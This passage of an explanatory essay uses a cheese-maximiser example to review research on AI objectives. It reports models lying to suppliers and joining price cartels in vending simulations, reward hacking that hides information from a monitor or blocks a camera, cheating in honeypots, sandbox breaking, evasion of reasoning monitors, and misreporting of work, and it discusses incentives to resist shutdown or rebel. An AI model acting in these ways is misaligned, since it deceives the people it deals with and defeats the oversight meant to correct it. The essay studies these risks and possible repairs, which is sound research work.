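Their company, Andon Labs, has since changed the rule. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the machine for a simulated year, with instructions to maximise profits and its bank balance. It will be "judged solely on your bank account balance at the end of one year", which is a snapshot score on the final day. Unsold drinks now count for nothing, so the agent does best by buying stock for most of the year and stopping when too few days remain to sell it. The dairy's agent stops building factories near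 the end for the same reason.

An idle agent would run out of money after 250 days, so it has to trade. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. But the agent runs only one vending machine, so profits can't compound as they do in a dairy that builds factories from its output. A year of this tests whether an agent can invest a few weeks ahead, but hardly tests the cheese maximiser's long building phase.

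Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) compared recent models from OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok). The company also runs an arena in which several agents operate competing vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
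| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

Each average comes from only five or six runs. Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5, so its lead over Grok 4.7 may be chance.

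Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if its written reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda. It told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused, and the new supplier matched the false price.

That lie raised the balance, and the score didn't penalise it because the objective leaves out honesty, just as maximising cheese leaves out the valley's woods and vegetables. But the highest-scoring model never lied, so dishonesty wasn't necessary to do well. The agents also didn't treat all profitable misconduct alike. Opus 5.5 repeatedly turned down price-fixing but still lied about prices. Perhaps training had taught it to avoid price-fixing more thoroughly than lying, but the balances don't show whether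 it did.

The agents could also break their agreements with each other. In an earlier arena test, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

A low balance can be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's later model Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Andon Labs found that the model recognised the benchmark and recalled details of the original paper. When a supplier closed down or a customer complained, the model suspected a test. It placed small orders, missed bulk prices and bargained weakly. Its score may therefore reflect how it responds to a suspected test as well as how well it can run a business.

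*AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer vending test, similarly notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Epoch AI, a research organisation tracking AI progress, describes Vending-Bench 2 as a test of reliability over long tasks. Vending-Bench 2 results show how well a model increases its balance when told to, and by which methods, but they don't show that the model would want money if nobody had asked it to make any.

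### Tasks where more is not better

With a bank balance, more is always better. Many real tasks are different. Suppose the owner wants 50 tonnes of cheese in her warehouse, enough to cover a bad month but not so much that it rots. If the stock is S tonnes, she could give the agent a daily score of

100 − (S − 50)²/25

The agent scores 100 points at 50 tonnes, 96 at 40 or 60, 0 at 100, and −300 at 150. An agent that always adds cheese would do well for a while, then very badly. Its mistake would be clear from its score, whereas the cheese maximiser's score keeps rising as it does harm.

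Living things face many problems of this kind. A body that is too cold needs warmth, but too much warmth kills it. Homeostasis is the biological term for the ability to keep quantities such as body temperature within a range.

Researchers have given language models simple text-only tasks based on this idea. In some, the model has to keep one or more quantities near a target. In others, it has to use a resource sustainably, or balance several goals when each extra unit of progress on a goal is worth less than the last. At each step, the model sees the current amounts and receives a reward.

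In the failures the researchers describe, the model managed the task at first, then began pushing a single quantity higher and higher. It continued even after its rewards had turned negative, and it usually didn't recover. Its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, was still far from full, so the model hadn't run out of room for the instructions.

One interpretation is that language models have an underlying tendency to maximise one quantity without limit, which would make them closer to the cheese maximiser than their normal behaviour suggests. But language models also tend to continue patterns in their own earlier output. After a model has added cheese for twenty steps, adding more may simply be the most likely next step. The model would then overfill the warehouse even if it had no goal for how much cheese to store.

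These tasks measure obedience, because the model has a target and sees how far it has moved from that target. The failures show that an agent can act like a maximiser even when its instructions and rewards both favour moderation. They don't show that the agent planned to do so, and most of the behaviour that makes the cheese maximiser dangerous, such as guarding its power supply, depends on planning.

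### Whether a goal survives a long run

If a model can lose track of a target range, it may also lose track of its main goal. Researchers call this goal drift. A cheese maximiser whose goal changed after a month would be much less dangerous than one that kept the same goal for a billion years.

*Technical Report* (2025) tested whether language-model agents drift from their goals over long runs. In one part, an agent with a main goal first worked towards a temporary one, and the researchers then checked whether it returned to the main goal. Every agent except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and longer periods on the temporary goal led to more drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only minimally, even after 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

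The agents drifted more through inaction than through action. In the dairy, an agent that had spent months buying cows on the owner's orders and was then told to concentrate on feeding customers might buy few new cows but fail to sell the ones it no longer needed. The models' stated goals also matched their behaviour fairly well, in that those that drifted further were more likely to state a goal that differed from the assigned one.

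Newer models resist goal drift better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most leading models generally kept to their goal when something in the task pressured them to abandon it. The researchers then gave stronger models a record of earlier steps in which a weaker agent had drifted. In a simulated stock market, many of the stronger models continued in the same direction.

This supports the idea that habit explains some apparent goals. If a model adopts a new direction because of the steps already written, its behaviour may reflect those steps more than any lasting aim. These experiments come closer than Vending-Bench to testing for a lasting goal, because they change the conditions and check what behaviour remains. But the researchers supplied the goals, so a model that resists drift might just be consistently obedient.

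### What training on a flawed reward produces

Training experiments give better evidence about the pursuit of reward, because the researchers control the reward and can compare it with the result they wanted. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a language model's answers move further and further towards a flawed score. A large model stood in for human judges, and smaller models that had learned to imitate its judgements supplied the proxy. When the researchers picked the answer with the highest proxy score from many attempts, the true score followed a curve of the form

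d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers differ from the original model's usual answers, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how fast the improvement fades. The valley's cheese had a true value of c − c²/2000, which is the same formula with d = c, α = 1 and β = 1/2000.

Later work shows that the fall isn't inevitable. In Karwowski and colleagues' small simulated worlds, the true reward rose and then fell in only about a fifth of cases. The result can depend on how far ahead the training makes an agent look. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) examines this through multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through a bad strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

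Suppose the dairy's agent writes the quality checks on Monday and makes the cheese on Tuesday. The owner gives it one point on Monday if every check is correct, and one on Tuesday if the cheese passes. A thorough list earns the Monday point and gives the cheese a 60 per cent chance of passing, so it is worth 1.6 points on average. A list with one check, that the cheese must be yellow, also earns the Monday point, and the cheese is certain to pass, so it is worth two points. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favours the useless list.

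Under MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the agent's target leaves out later rewards. It learns to maximise

reward now + approval now

Approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. If the owner prefers the thorough list and gives it an extra 0.3 points, it scores 1.3 under MONA and the useless list scores 1. Under ordinary reinforcement learning with the same extra points, the thorough list would score 1.9 and the useless one would still win with 2. The owner doesn't have to recognise the trick, as long as she thinks the thorough list is more useful.

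Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three artificial settings:

- **Writing tests for code.** A language model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little of the problem.
- **Reviewing loans.** A language model judged simulated loan applications. The applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed, but a monitor looked for any mention of nationality in the model's notes.
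- **Moving blocks.** A small program earned points in a grid by moving a block to a target while a camera watched. The intended result was to score with one block.

The two text-based settings used language models based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each of their tasks had two steps. The grid allowed longer sequences.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a multi-step hack in every setting. The coding agent wrote tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. The loan agent learned to pass on nationality in a hidden form, and the grid agent blocked the camera and then scored twice. MONA prevented the hack in each case.

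The results for code match the pattern in over-optimisation curves. Over ten repetitions, ordinary reinforcement learning achieved high measured reward, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent scored lower on measured reward but did much better on the separate tests, so choosing by training score alone would have picked the wrong agent.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested different kinds of approval. More accurate judgements of future usefulness produced better behaviour, though even noisy judgements could work well. Multi-step hacking could return when approval depended on the actual outcome. In the dairy, this would happen if the owner waited until Tuesday and approved whichever list had led to more passes. The useless list would then earn her approval, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would learn to write it.

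This evidence concerns the pursuit of training reward. It supports one part of the argument about the cheese maximiser, which is that an agent that learns from later rewards can learn to prepare for them in ways its designers dislike. Two steps were enough for this to happen, so the danger doesn't require a horizon of billions of years. But Farquhar and colleagues built each setting so that a hack was available, and they call these agents model organisms, like the laboratory animals used to study disease. The tests show that such hacking can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

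The trained agents also may not have wanted reward for its own sake. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, and an agent may keep that behaviour without thinking about the reward. To tell the difference, researchers would need to see what the agent did once the hack no longer earned reward.

### Cheating in current models

Recent systems still exploit weak scores. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often models cheated in a honeypot, a task designed to offer an illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs and its successor, Fable 5.2, in 34 per cent.

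In some runs, the first line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only slightly, to 53 per cent, but Fable 5.2's fell to 7 per cent. Fable 5.2 seemed to be the first model that cheated much less when told it was in a test.

Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time across a wider set of honeypots, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5, the next lowest. But its answers sometimes misdescribed its solutions. It also exploited weaknesses in a programming task that wasn't designed as a honeypot, and peralice judged that it lied and exaggerated about as often as Opus 5.5. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

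Anthropic tested its own models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by going outside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with looser restrictions on some kinds of work.

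OpenAI's results are less encouraging. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the company's report on two new models. Both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of this kind, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading systems that monitor a model's written reasoning.

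These findings concern how agents complete assigned tasks. A model that cheats on a programming task may have learned in training that passing the checks earns reward, or it may be trying too hard to do what the user asked. Either would explain why it exploits the checks, even if it doesn't care about the result after the task is over.

The sandbox figures fell a lot, but models may behave better because they recognise the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 to have treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a substantive choice, in 43 per cent of behavioural audits, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic based this on evidence from inside the model as well as on what it wrote. But cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's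 behaviour, or in which direction.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 per cent of all audits, but never in the 43 per cent that it treats as tests. It then misbehaves in about 7 per cent of the rest (4 divided by 0.57), so using the overall figure for those audits would be a serious but limited error. If the model had treated 95 per cent of the audits as tests, the same overall figure would mean that it misbehaved in 80 per cent of the rest.

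### How to look for an endless goal

None of these studies found an agent pursuing an unbounded goal over all of time, and none could easily have done so. The vending agents were told to maximise their money over one year. Until close to the end of that year, an agent following this instruction would behave in much the same way as one that wanted ever more money with no end date, even if both worked perfectly.

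The last few days of the year would be more informative. Suppose an agent can order drinks on day 360 that won't arrive until day 370. The order would only lower its end-of-year score. An agent that cared about profits for ever might place it anyway, if it expected to keep the business. Researchers would have to rule out carelessness, perhaps by checking whether the agent could state the deadline correctly and whether it made the same choice in repeated runs.

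Researchers could also change the instruction's wording. If a model asked to earn $5,000 stops there and hands over the business, it was probably pursuing profit earlier because it was told to. If it secretly keeps pursuing profit, and does the same in a bakery, a library and a hospital where nobody has mentioned money, that is much stronger evidence of a persistent goal. It would still not show whether the goal had a limit, since no test can last long enough to observe an endless plan.

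The cheese-year agent loses almost nothing by behaving well while the owner is watching, so a clean record over one simulated year is weak evidence against a similar goal in a model that can recognise a test. It is better evidence about models that can't, such as the 2025 agents that forgot to restock the machine.

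## Ways of changing the objective and their limits

The cheese-year agent maximises ∫₀^∞ S(t) dt, the cheese stock summed over all time. The owner could change the period covered, the quantity inside the integral, or how hard the agent searches for the highest result. She could also let the agent learn what she wants as it works, or reward it for behaving well. Each change removes some of the agent's reasons to do harm but leaves others.

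### Deadlines and discounting

A deadline stops the integral at a date T, and a discount rate r multiplies the stock at time t by e^(−rt). In a 2026 online discussion of harmless preferences that developers might build into AI systems on purpose, somebody suggested a wish to keep a tungsten cube on an AI executive's desk:

utility = ∫₀^∞ e^(−0.231t) · 1[cube on desk at time t] dt

The term in square brackets is 1 while the cube is on the desk and 0 otherwise. The rate 0.231 is ln 2 divided by 3, so the weight halves every three years, a fall of about 21 per cent a year. A cube that stays on the desk forever scores about 4.33 cube-years, half of them in the first three years. The years after year 30 contribute about a thousandth of the total.

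This agent has almost no reason to send out probes that might protect the cube a thousand years from now, because a year of keeping the cube at that point counts for only about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as much as a year now. But it would lose nearly all the value it expects if a cleaner threw the cube away tomorrow. If there is a 10 per cent chance of this, and locking the office would prevent it, then locking the office is worth 0.43 cube-years, about as much as five months with the cube on the desk.

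At the same discount rate, the dairy's agent would build no factories, because the 10 per cent return on investment is below that rate. It would still turn customers away. When a customer eats a tonne of frozen cheese, the agent loses up to 10¹⁰ tonne-years without discounting and only 4.33 with it. But discounting reduces the value of making a tonne by the same factor, so feeding a customer still cancels out the value of making the cheese.

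Discounting also fails if cheese production can grow faster than the discount rate. If the dairy could grow by 30 per cent a year, it would always score more by waiting longer, as in the endless dairy. The cube avoids this problem because the score depends only on whether a cube is there, so a thousand cubes score no more than one.

A deadline rules out long projects. An agent that must deliver a sandwich within the hour has no time to take over the world first. But if the hour passes without a sandwich and the agent is still running, every ordinary plan scores zero. Any plan with even a tiny chance of success then ranks above them, such as seizing the world's laboratories in the hope of inventing time travel. The owner could avoid this by shutting the agent down at the deadline, but until then the agent has the usual reasons to resist shutdown.

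### A cap on cheese

Suppose the owner wants 50 tonnes in store at the end of the year. She replaces the integral with a score of 1 if the stock on the last day is at least 50 tonnes, and 0 otherwise. A stock of 81,000 tonnes now scores no more than a stock of 50, but the agent might still make extra cheese in case some is lost.

Suppose each vault holds its own 50 tonnes, and each extra vault cuts the chance of failure tenfold. The agent is certain to fail with no vaults. Its chance of success is 0.9 with one vault, 0.99 with two and 0.999 with three. The gains from each vault shrink (0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on) but never reach zero. Some writers on AI risk conclude that bounded utility doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that loses nothing by taking over the universe will do so even if it makes success only a tiny bit more certain.

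That last condition matters. If each vault costs 0.01 points, the agent maximises

1 − 10^(−n) − 0.01n

where n is the number of vaults. One vault scores 0.89, two score 0.97 and three score 0.969, so the agent stops at two. The remaining chance of failure is then 0.01, so no further precaution is worth more than 0.01 points to it. Even if a vault cost only a millionth of a point, the agent would stop at six.

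The agent stops so soon because each vault reduces the chance of failure so much. If n vaults instead left a failure chance of 1/(n + 1), the agent would build nine when each vault deducted 0.01 points from its score, and 999 when each deducted a millionth of a point. So a cap can work, but how well it works depends on the size of the deduction and on how quickly extra precautions lose their value.

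The agent ignores any side effect that its objective doesn't include. An agent scored only on having 50 tonnes of cheese has no reason to limit how much concrete it uses. The owner has to add penalties that cover everything she would mind losing. If she penalises the use of concrete but not of the villagers' water, the agent will have no reason to conserve the water. It will also disable its off switch if doing so carries no penalty and makes failure slightly less likely.

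The cap must also apply to the total over time. If the owner scores the agent on ∫ min(S, 50) dt, the agent earns up to 50 tonne-years every year while it runs. Over ten billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point is worth five billion tonne-years. The agent therefore has almost as much reason as before to guard its stock, even though it no longer needs an enormous one.

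Satisficing keeps the score but changes how the agent chooses a plan. The agent accepts any plan that meets a standard, such as a 95 per cent chance of having 50 tonnes. Two vaults meet it, so the agent can stop there even if vaults are free. But filling the valley with vaults also meets the standard, and so does building a second agent that maximises the chance of success. The rule doesn't rank the acceptable plans, so the result depends on which one the agent finds first. Some critics also call satisficing unstable because they expect a satisficer to try to become a maximiser. A maximiser would meet any standard that can be met, so becoming one could be an easy way to reach 95 per cent. The designer can make the agent try small plans first, but then most of the safety comes from the order of the search.

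### Choosing from the better plans at random

A few unusual plans often cause most of the harm from a flawed score. Suppose a human manager would choose each of 1,000 plans for the dairy equally often.

| Plans | Number | Cheese score | True value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 499 | 1 | 10 |
| Drain the river | 1 | 2 | −100 |

The manager almost never drains the river, as a maximiser would, but half the plans she chooses are poor. The average value of her chosen plans is about 4.9.

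Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent between these extremes, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with the example of a system whose objective is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the chance that some trusted source would choose each plan. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from those. When q is 1, it imitates the manager, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the plans she might choose.

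With q at 0.1, the quantilizer picks one of the top 100 plans in the table. It has a 1 per cent chance of draining the river and an average value of 8.9, well above the manager's. With q at 0.01, it picks one of the top ten, so the chance of draining the river is 10 per cent and the average value falls to −1.

The quantilizer's guarantee follows from how it samples. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So for any harm c that is never negative,

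average c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average c under the base distribution

The owner doesn't have to know what the harm is. If the manager's plans do little harm on average, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 does at most ten times that much on average, however badly the owner specified the cheese score. Taylor also proved that if the designer knows only that the base distribution's average harm is limited, no other rule can do better in the worst case.

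Quantilizing isn't always worth the risk. *When to use quantilization* concludes that it works best when some plans are both fairly common and much better than average. Suppose only 9 of the 1,000 plans were good and 990 were poor. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 would then average −1, while the manager would average about −0.01, so imitating the manager would be safer.

The guarantee can weaken quickly when the agent makes a new choice every day. Suppose draining the river takes ten daily steps, and a manager would take each step on one day in ten for unrelated reasons. She would take all ten in a row about once in ten billion tries. If each step also ranks in the top tenth of her actions for cheese, an agent that quantilizes daily with q at 0.1 is certain to take all ten. The designer can avoid this by applying the rule once to the whole ten-day plan, but then the agent can't easily respond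 to events.

Quantilizers are also only as safe as their base distribution. One critic argues that a quantilizer is practically a perfect optimiser whose plan has to fit into log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 20 bits when q is one in a million. This is a serious worry if the base distribution consists of random computer programs, because a short program might build a maximiser, but less so if it consists of things dairy managers actually do. A language model trained only to predict human text might supply such a distribution, but how to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

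### Goldilocks' Law

Another way to limit the search is to charge the agent for moving away from a safe starting point. Marklund and colleagues, whose earlier theorem concerned how much a fixed objective has to specify, study an agent that chooses probabilities P for its plans to maximise

λ × expected proxy reward − D(P, P₀)

Here P₀ is the starting set of probabilities, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent has moved from them, and λ is the optimisation pressure. The best choice multiplies each plan's starting probability by e^(λ × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

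For the 1,000 plans in the table, the average true value is 4.9 when λ is 0. It rises to about 7.5 when λ is 1.8, because the agent mostly picks good plans. When λ is 4.6, the average is about −8, and it approaches −100 as λ grows. The cheese score keeps rising as λ increases, so the owner can't use it to find the best λ.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply about what people want, some proxy and some positive λ give a better result than the best policy chosen with no information. The theorem assumes a finite number of policies and outcomes, and some chance that policies which looked equally good in advance turn out to differ in true value.

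This covers only the lower extreme, where the agent doesn't optimise at all. The claim that too much pressure leads to catastrophe comes from their earlier theorem, which makes stronger assumptions about independent rewards. Goldilocks' Law also shows only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, not how to find them, and the improvement could be tiny.

AI companies already limit optimisation in similar ways. They often penalise a language model for moving far from its original behaviour during reinforcement learning, and they can stop training early. Marklund and colleagues point out that these limits also reduce the good a system can do, so a designer who wants more from it will be tempted to relax them.

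### Targets, several goals and rules about actions

The score of 100 − (S − 50)²/25 from the last section gives the agent a target of 50 tonnes, so it has no reason to hoard. It still has a reason to control its surroundings. If the agent's stock averages m tonnes and has a variance of v, its expected score is

100 − ((m − 50)² + v)/25

If the stock averages exactly 50 tonnes with a standard deviation of 5, the agent loses one point a day. It would therefore give up as much as a point a day for thicker walls or for customers with more predictable demand. The owner can reduce this incentive by giving full marks for any stock between 40 and 60 tonnes, since the stock would then fall outside the range on only about one day in twenty.

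She could also reward several things at once, such as log(cheese) + log(bread) + log(vegetables). Each extra unit of a good then adds less than the last, so the agent gains most by producing more of whichever good is scarcest. But a logarithm grows without limit, and each doubling of all three goods adds the same amount. The agent would keep expanding, and anything missing from the list would suffer as the valley's birds did.

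Another option is to score the agent's actions instead of their results. The owner could compare her agent with an imaginary reference dairy that cares only about profit. Each day, the agent earns one point for doing what that dairy would do if the action is lawful, or for doing nothing if the dairy would break the law. Anything else scores zero, so an illegal act never earns the point, however much cheese it would produce.

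An agent that gets a point for each day it acts legally may still break the law if it maximises its total over time. Suppose the owner plans to close the dairy tomorrow, but the agent could forge a letter today that keeps it open for another 10,000 days. This would lose the agent today's point but let it earn 10,000 more, so it would forge the letter. To prevent this, the owner needs either a rule that excludes illegal acts from the agent's options whenever it chooses, or an agent that considers only today's point.

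A developer also has to build the reference dairy, and could do so by training an unrestricted profit-maximiser first and then training a second agent to imitate its lawful actions. That might roughly double the cost of training, and it doesn't help if the first agent does serious harm before anyone can copy it. An agent that follows the law may also do a lot of damage, for instance by buying all the water rights in the valley.

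Marklund and colleagues argue that an owner who judges actions directly gives up the great promise of very capable AI, which is that it could do things people don't know how to do. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing which actions lead to a cure, but she can't list the right actions in advance.

### Approval and uncertainty about the goal

MONA, the training method described in the last section, counts only the current reward and the overseer's approval, so the agent has no reason to set up a trick today that would increase its reward tomorrow. The agent still has a reason to impress the overseer, so it may learn to propose plans that sound better than they are. The agent also misses good plans whose value the overseer can't see. If the dairy's agent has to spend nine days preparing for a wedding, the owner must recognise the value of each day's preparation before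 any cheese appears.

Instead of fixing an objective in advance, the owner could make the agent uncertain about it. In an assistance game, the agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn what they are from her behaviour. Write θ for one possible set of preferences. The agent maximises

E[U_θ(history)]

where the average covers every θ that the agent considers possible. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the owner would welcome a new canal, worth 10 points to her, and a 40 per cent chance that she would hate it, at a loss of 20. Building the canal has an expected value of −2. If the agent asks first and she refuses whenever she would hate it, the expected value is 6. The agent therefore gains by leaving her able to say no.

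That reason weakens as the agent becomes more certain. If it is 99.9 per cent sure that she would welcome the canal, asking is worth 9.99 points and building without asking is worth 9.97. If she also mistakenly refuses one good plan in twenty, asking is worth only about 9.5, so the agent has a reason to build without asking. The agent can also be confidently wrong. If it never considered that she might care about wild birds, nothing she does will lead it to conclude that she does.

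Marklund and colleagues think that learning preferences continually could help, because their theorem concerns an objective fixed before the agent learns about the world. People can correct an agent that keeps learning when they see what it does, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and pick up clues from its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues leave open under what conditions continual learning would avert catastrophe.

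### Satisfying cheap preferences

All these repairs assume that the agent ends up with the objective its designer chose. Training might instead leave it with preferences that nobody intended. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider granting some of these. If an AI system wants a grader to give its work a high score, for example, its developers lose almost nothing by supplying the score. Refusing gives the system a reason to get the score by deception. The essay compares this to hunger, which can lead a decent person to steal if there is no honest way to eat.

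The AI system's score becomes a guaranteed reward, which it loses if anyone catches it undermining its developers, plus an optional bonus for good work. To set the guaranteed reward, the developers let the system choose, on a real task, between receiving it for certain and a 99 per cent chance of whatever it wants most that is easy to provide, with a neutral result otherwise. They adjust the reward until the system is roughly indifferent. In theory, a system whose preferences are all easy to satisfy won't then attempt a takeover unless its chance of success is higher than 0.99 times the chance that the developers keep their word. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that they will, it would need about an 89 per cent chance of success.

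Redwood Research says that rewarding the system could fail if it has other, more ambitious preferences, is confident that it can seize control, or doubts that the developers will deliver the reward. Ambitious preferences could even make the reward harmful. If 90% of a system's motivation is a wish for high scores and 10% is a wish for power, giving it high scores leaves power as the main thing it still wants. But it could still lose the scores, which should make it more cautious than a system that wanted only power.

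Giving a system the score it seeks might also make it lazy. The pursuit of a high score may be what keeps a coding agent working after its program has failed the tests ten times. Some reviewers of the essay thought a loss of usefulness was nearly certain, while others found it hard to see why there would be any. Redwood Research suggests measuring the effect before using the method widely. It also thinks the method might help with work that people can't easily check, such as safety research, because a system that already has its score may focus more on doing the work well.

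Developers could also learn less from a generously rewarded system. They would see fewer natural examples of misbehaviour, and might dismiss signs of serious trouble as harmless quirks.

Finding out what a system wants is already difficult. The essay's author twice offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for good work, and a 90 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model chose the donation once and declined to choose the other time, and both times it denied having preferences of this kind. When it chose the donation, the author had accidentally made that option at least as good as the alternative. The trials are therefore very weak evidence of what the model wants, if it wants anything.

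Developers might avoid this problem by training the system to have an easily satisfied preference that they choose, such as for the cube to stay on the desk. They could keep the cube there without affecting how they trained or used the system. But training with rewards may give the system a preference for reward anyway, in which case the preference about the cube would only be a second one.

If the dairy's agent needs a high reading on the warehouse counter only once, the owner can easily satisfy it by typing in the largest number the counter can show. But if the agent maximises cheese-years and thinks it has an even chance of seizing control and gaining 10¹³ tonne-years, she has to offer it more than 5 × 10¹² tonne-years to be sure of its cooperation.

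### Making rebellion a bad gamble

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a way to lower that price. Developers would train AI systems to treat extra resources as worth less and less, ideally according to the formula

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α sets how risk-averse it is. This is a smooth cap: more money is always better, but utility never goes above 1. If nothing were uncertain, the agent would still choose the plan that made it richest, so the formula protects people only when rebellion might fail.

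Suppose α is 0.01. A system thinks that a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of giving it vast wealth, and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It also thinks that there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay what they promise. It prefers to cooperate when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01w)) > 0.5

which means that w must be at least $394. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that is worth about 10 cents a day. With an α ten thousand times smaller, the system would be almost neutral about gambles of $1,000, and the price of cooperation would rise to $3.94 million.

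Making α too large causes a different problem, because an extremely risk-averse system would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

The system must also be able to use its pay in a way that a later disaster can't undo. Thornley, who has defended the proposal in online discussions, calls this banking. An agent that wants to create as many paperclips as possible can bank its pay by making some. One that wants paperclip-years, the equivalent of cheese-years, keeps credit for every year that its clips have already lasted. Banking is harder with a snapshot score, such as the number of paperclips that exist in the year 3000, because the agent has to protect its clips until then, perhaps by launching them into space.

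A system whose salary has a present value of $800 already has 99.97 per cent of its maximum utility, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were higher than that. A reader of the proposal worried that such systems would rebel only once nobody could stop them, so people would get no warning from earlier, failed attempts. The reply was that people could pay a system to reveal evidence of its own misalignment, which would give a similar warning without the damage.

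A system that cooperates for little money is also harder to motivate to do good work. Thornley accepts that a system with $500 is 99.3 per cent of the way to its maximum utility, so no bonus can add more than 0.7 per cent. If honest advice carried even slightly more than a 0.7 per cent risk of losing the basic pay, the system would rather tell people what they wanted to hear. He suggests paying the basic sum almost regardless of the advice, and adding a bonus once people can judge how good the advice was. The basic sum could also be lower, which would leave more room for a bonus. A system guaranteed $100 would still prefer that to a rebellion with up to a 63 per cent chance of success.

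A designer can combine several of these repairs, as with the cube, which has both a discount and a limit of one. Combining them helps only where one repair removes an incentive that another leaves in place.

| Repair | Incentive removed | Incentive left | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | To prepare for anything after it | To resist interference before it; to try long shots if the agent misses it | Projects that pay off later |
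| Discounting | To make sacrifices for the distant future | To guard the stock now; to wait if growth beats the discount | Slow investments, such as factories |
| Cap on the total, with a price on resources | To make cheese beyond the cap | To take any precaution that costs less than it gains | Anything above the cap |
| Satisficing | To improve on a plan that is good enough | To use any plan that meets the standard, perhaps by becoming a maximiser | Better plans that the agent doesn't look for |
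| Quantilizer | To seek out the single highest-scoring plan | To favour harmful plans that are common in the base distribution | Plans that people would almost never think of |
| Limited optimisation pressure | To move far from safe behaviour for a small gain | To exploit the proxy as pressure rises | The benefits of greater capability |
| Target range | To hoard | To control anything that might disturb the target | Output above the range |
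| Several goals with diminishing returns | To sacrifice one listed goal for another | To expand, and to neglect whatever the list omits | Some output of each good |
| Rules about actions | To break the rules for more cheese | To do lawful harm; to break a rule now if later points count | Methods that nobody knows how to judge |
| Myopic training with approval | To set up tricks that pay off later | To impress the overseer now | Plans whose value the overseer can't foresee |
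| Uncertainty about the goal | To act without asking while in doubt | To bypass people once confident | Time spent asking |
| Satisfying cheap preferences | To cheat for something people would give freely | To pursue ambitious goals | Possibly effort |
| Risk aversion about resources | To gamble on rebellion for a huge prize | To rebel when success is almost certain | Willingness to risk basic pay for better work |
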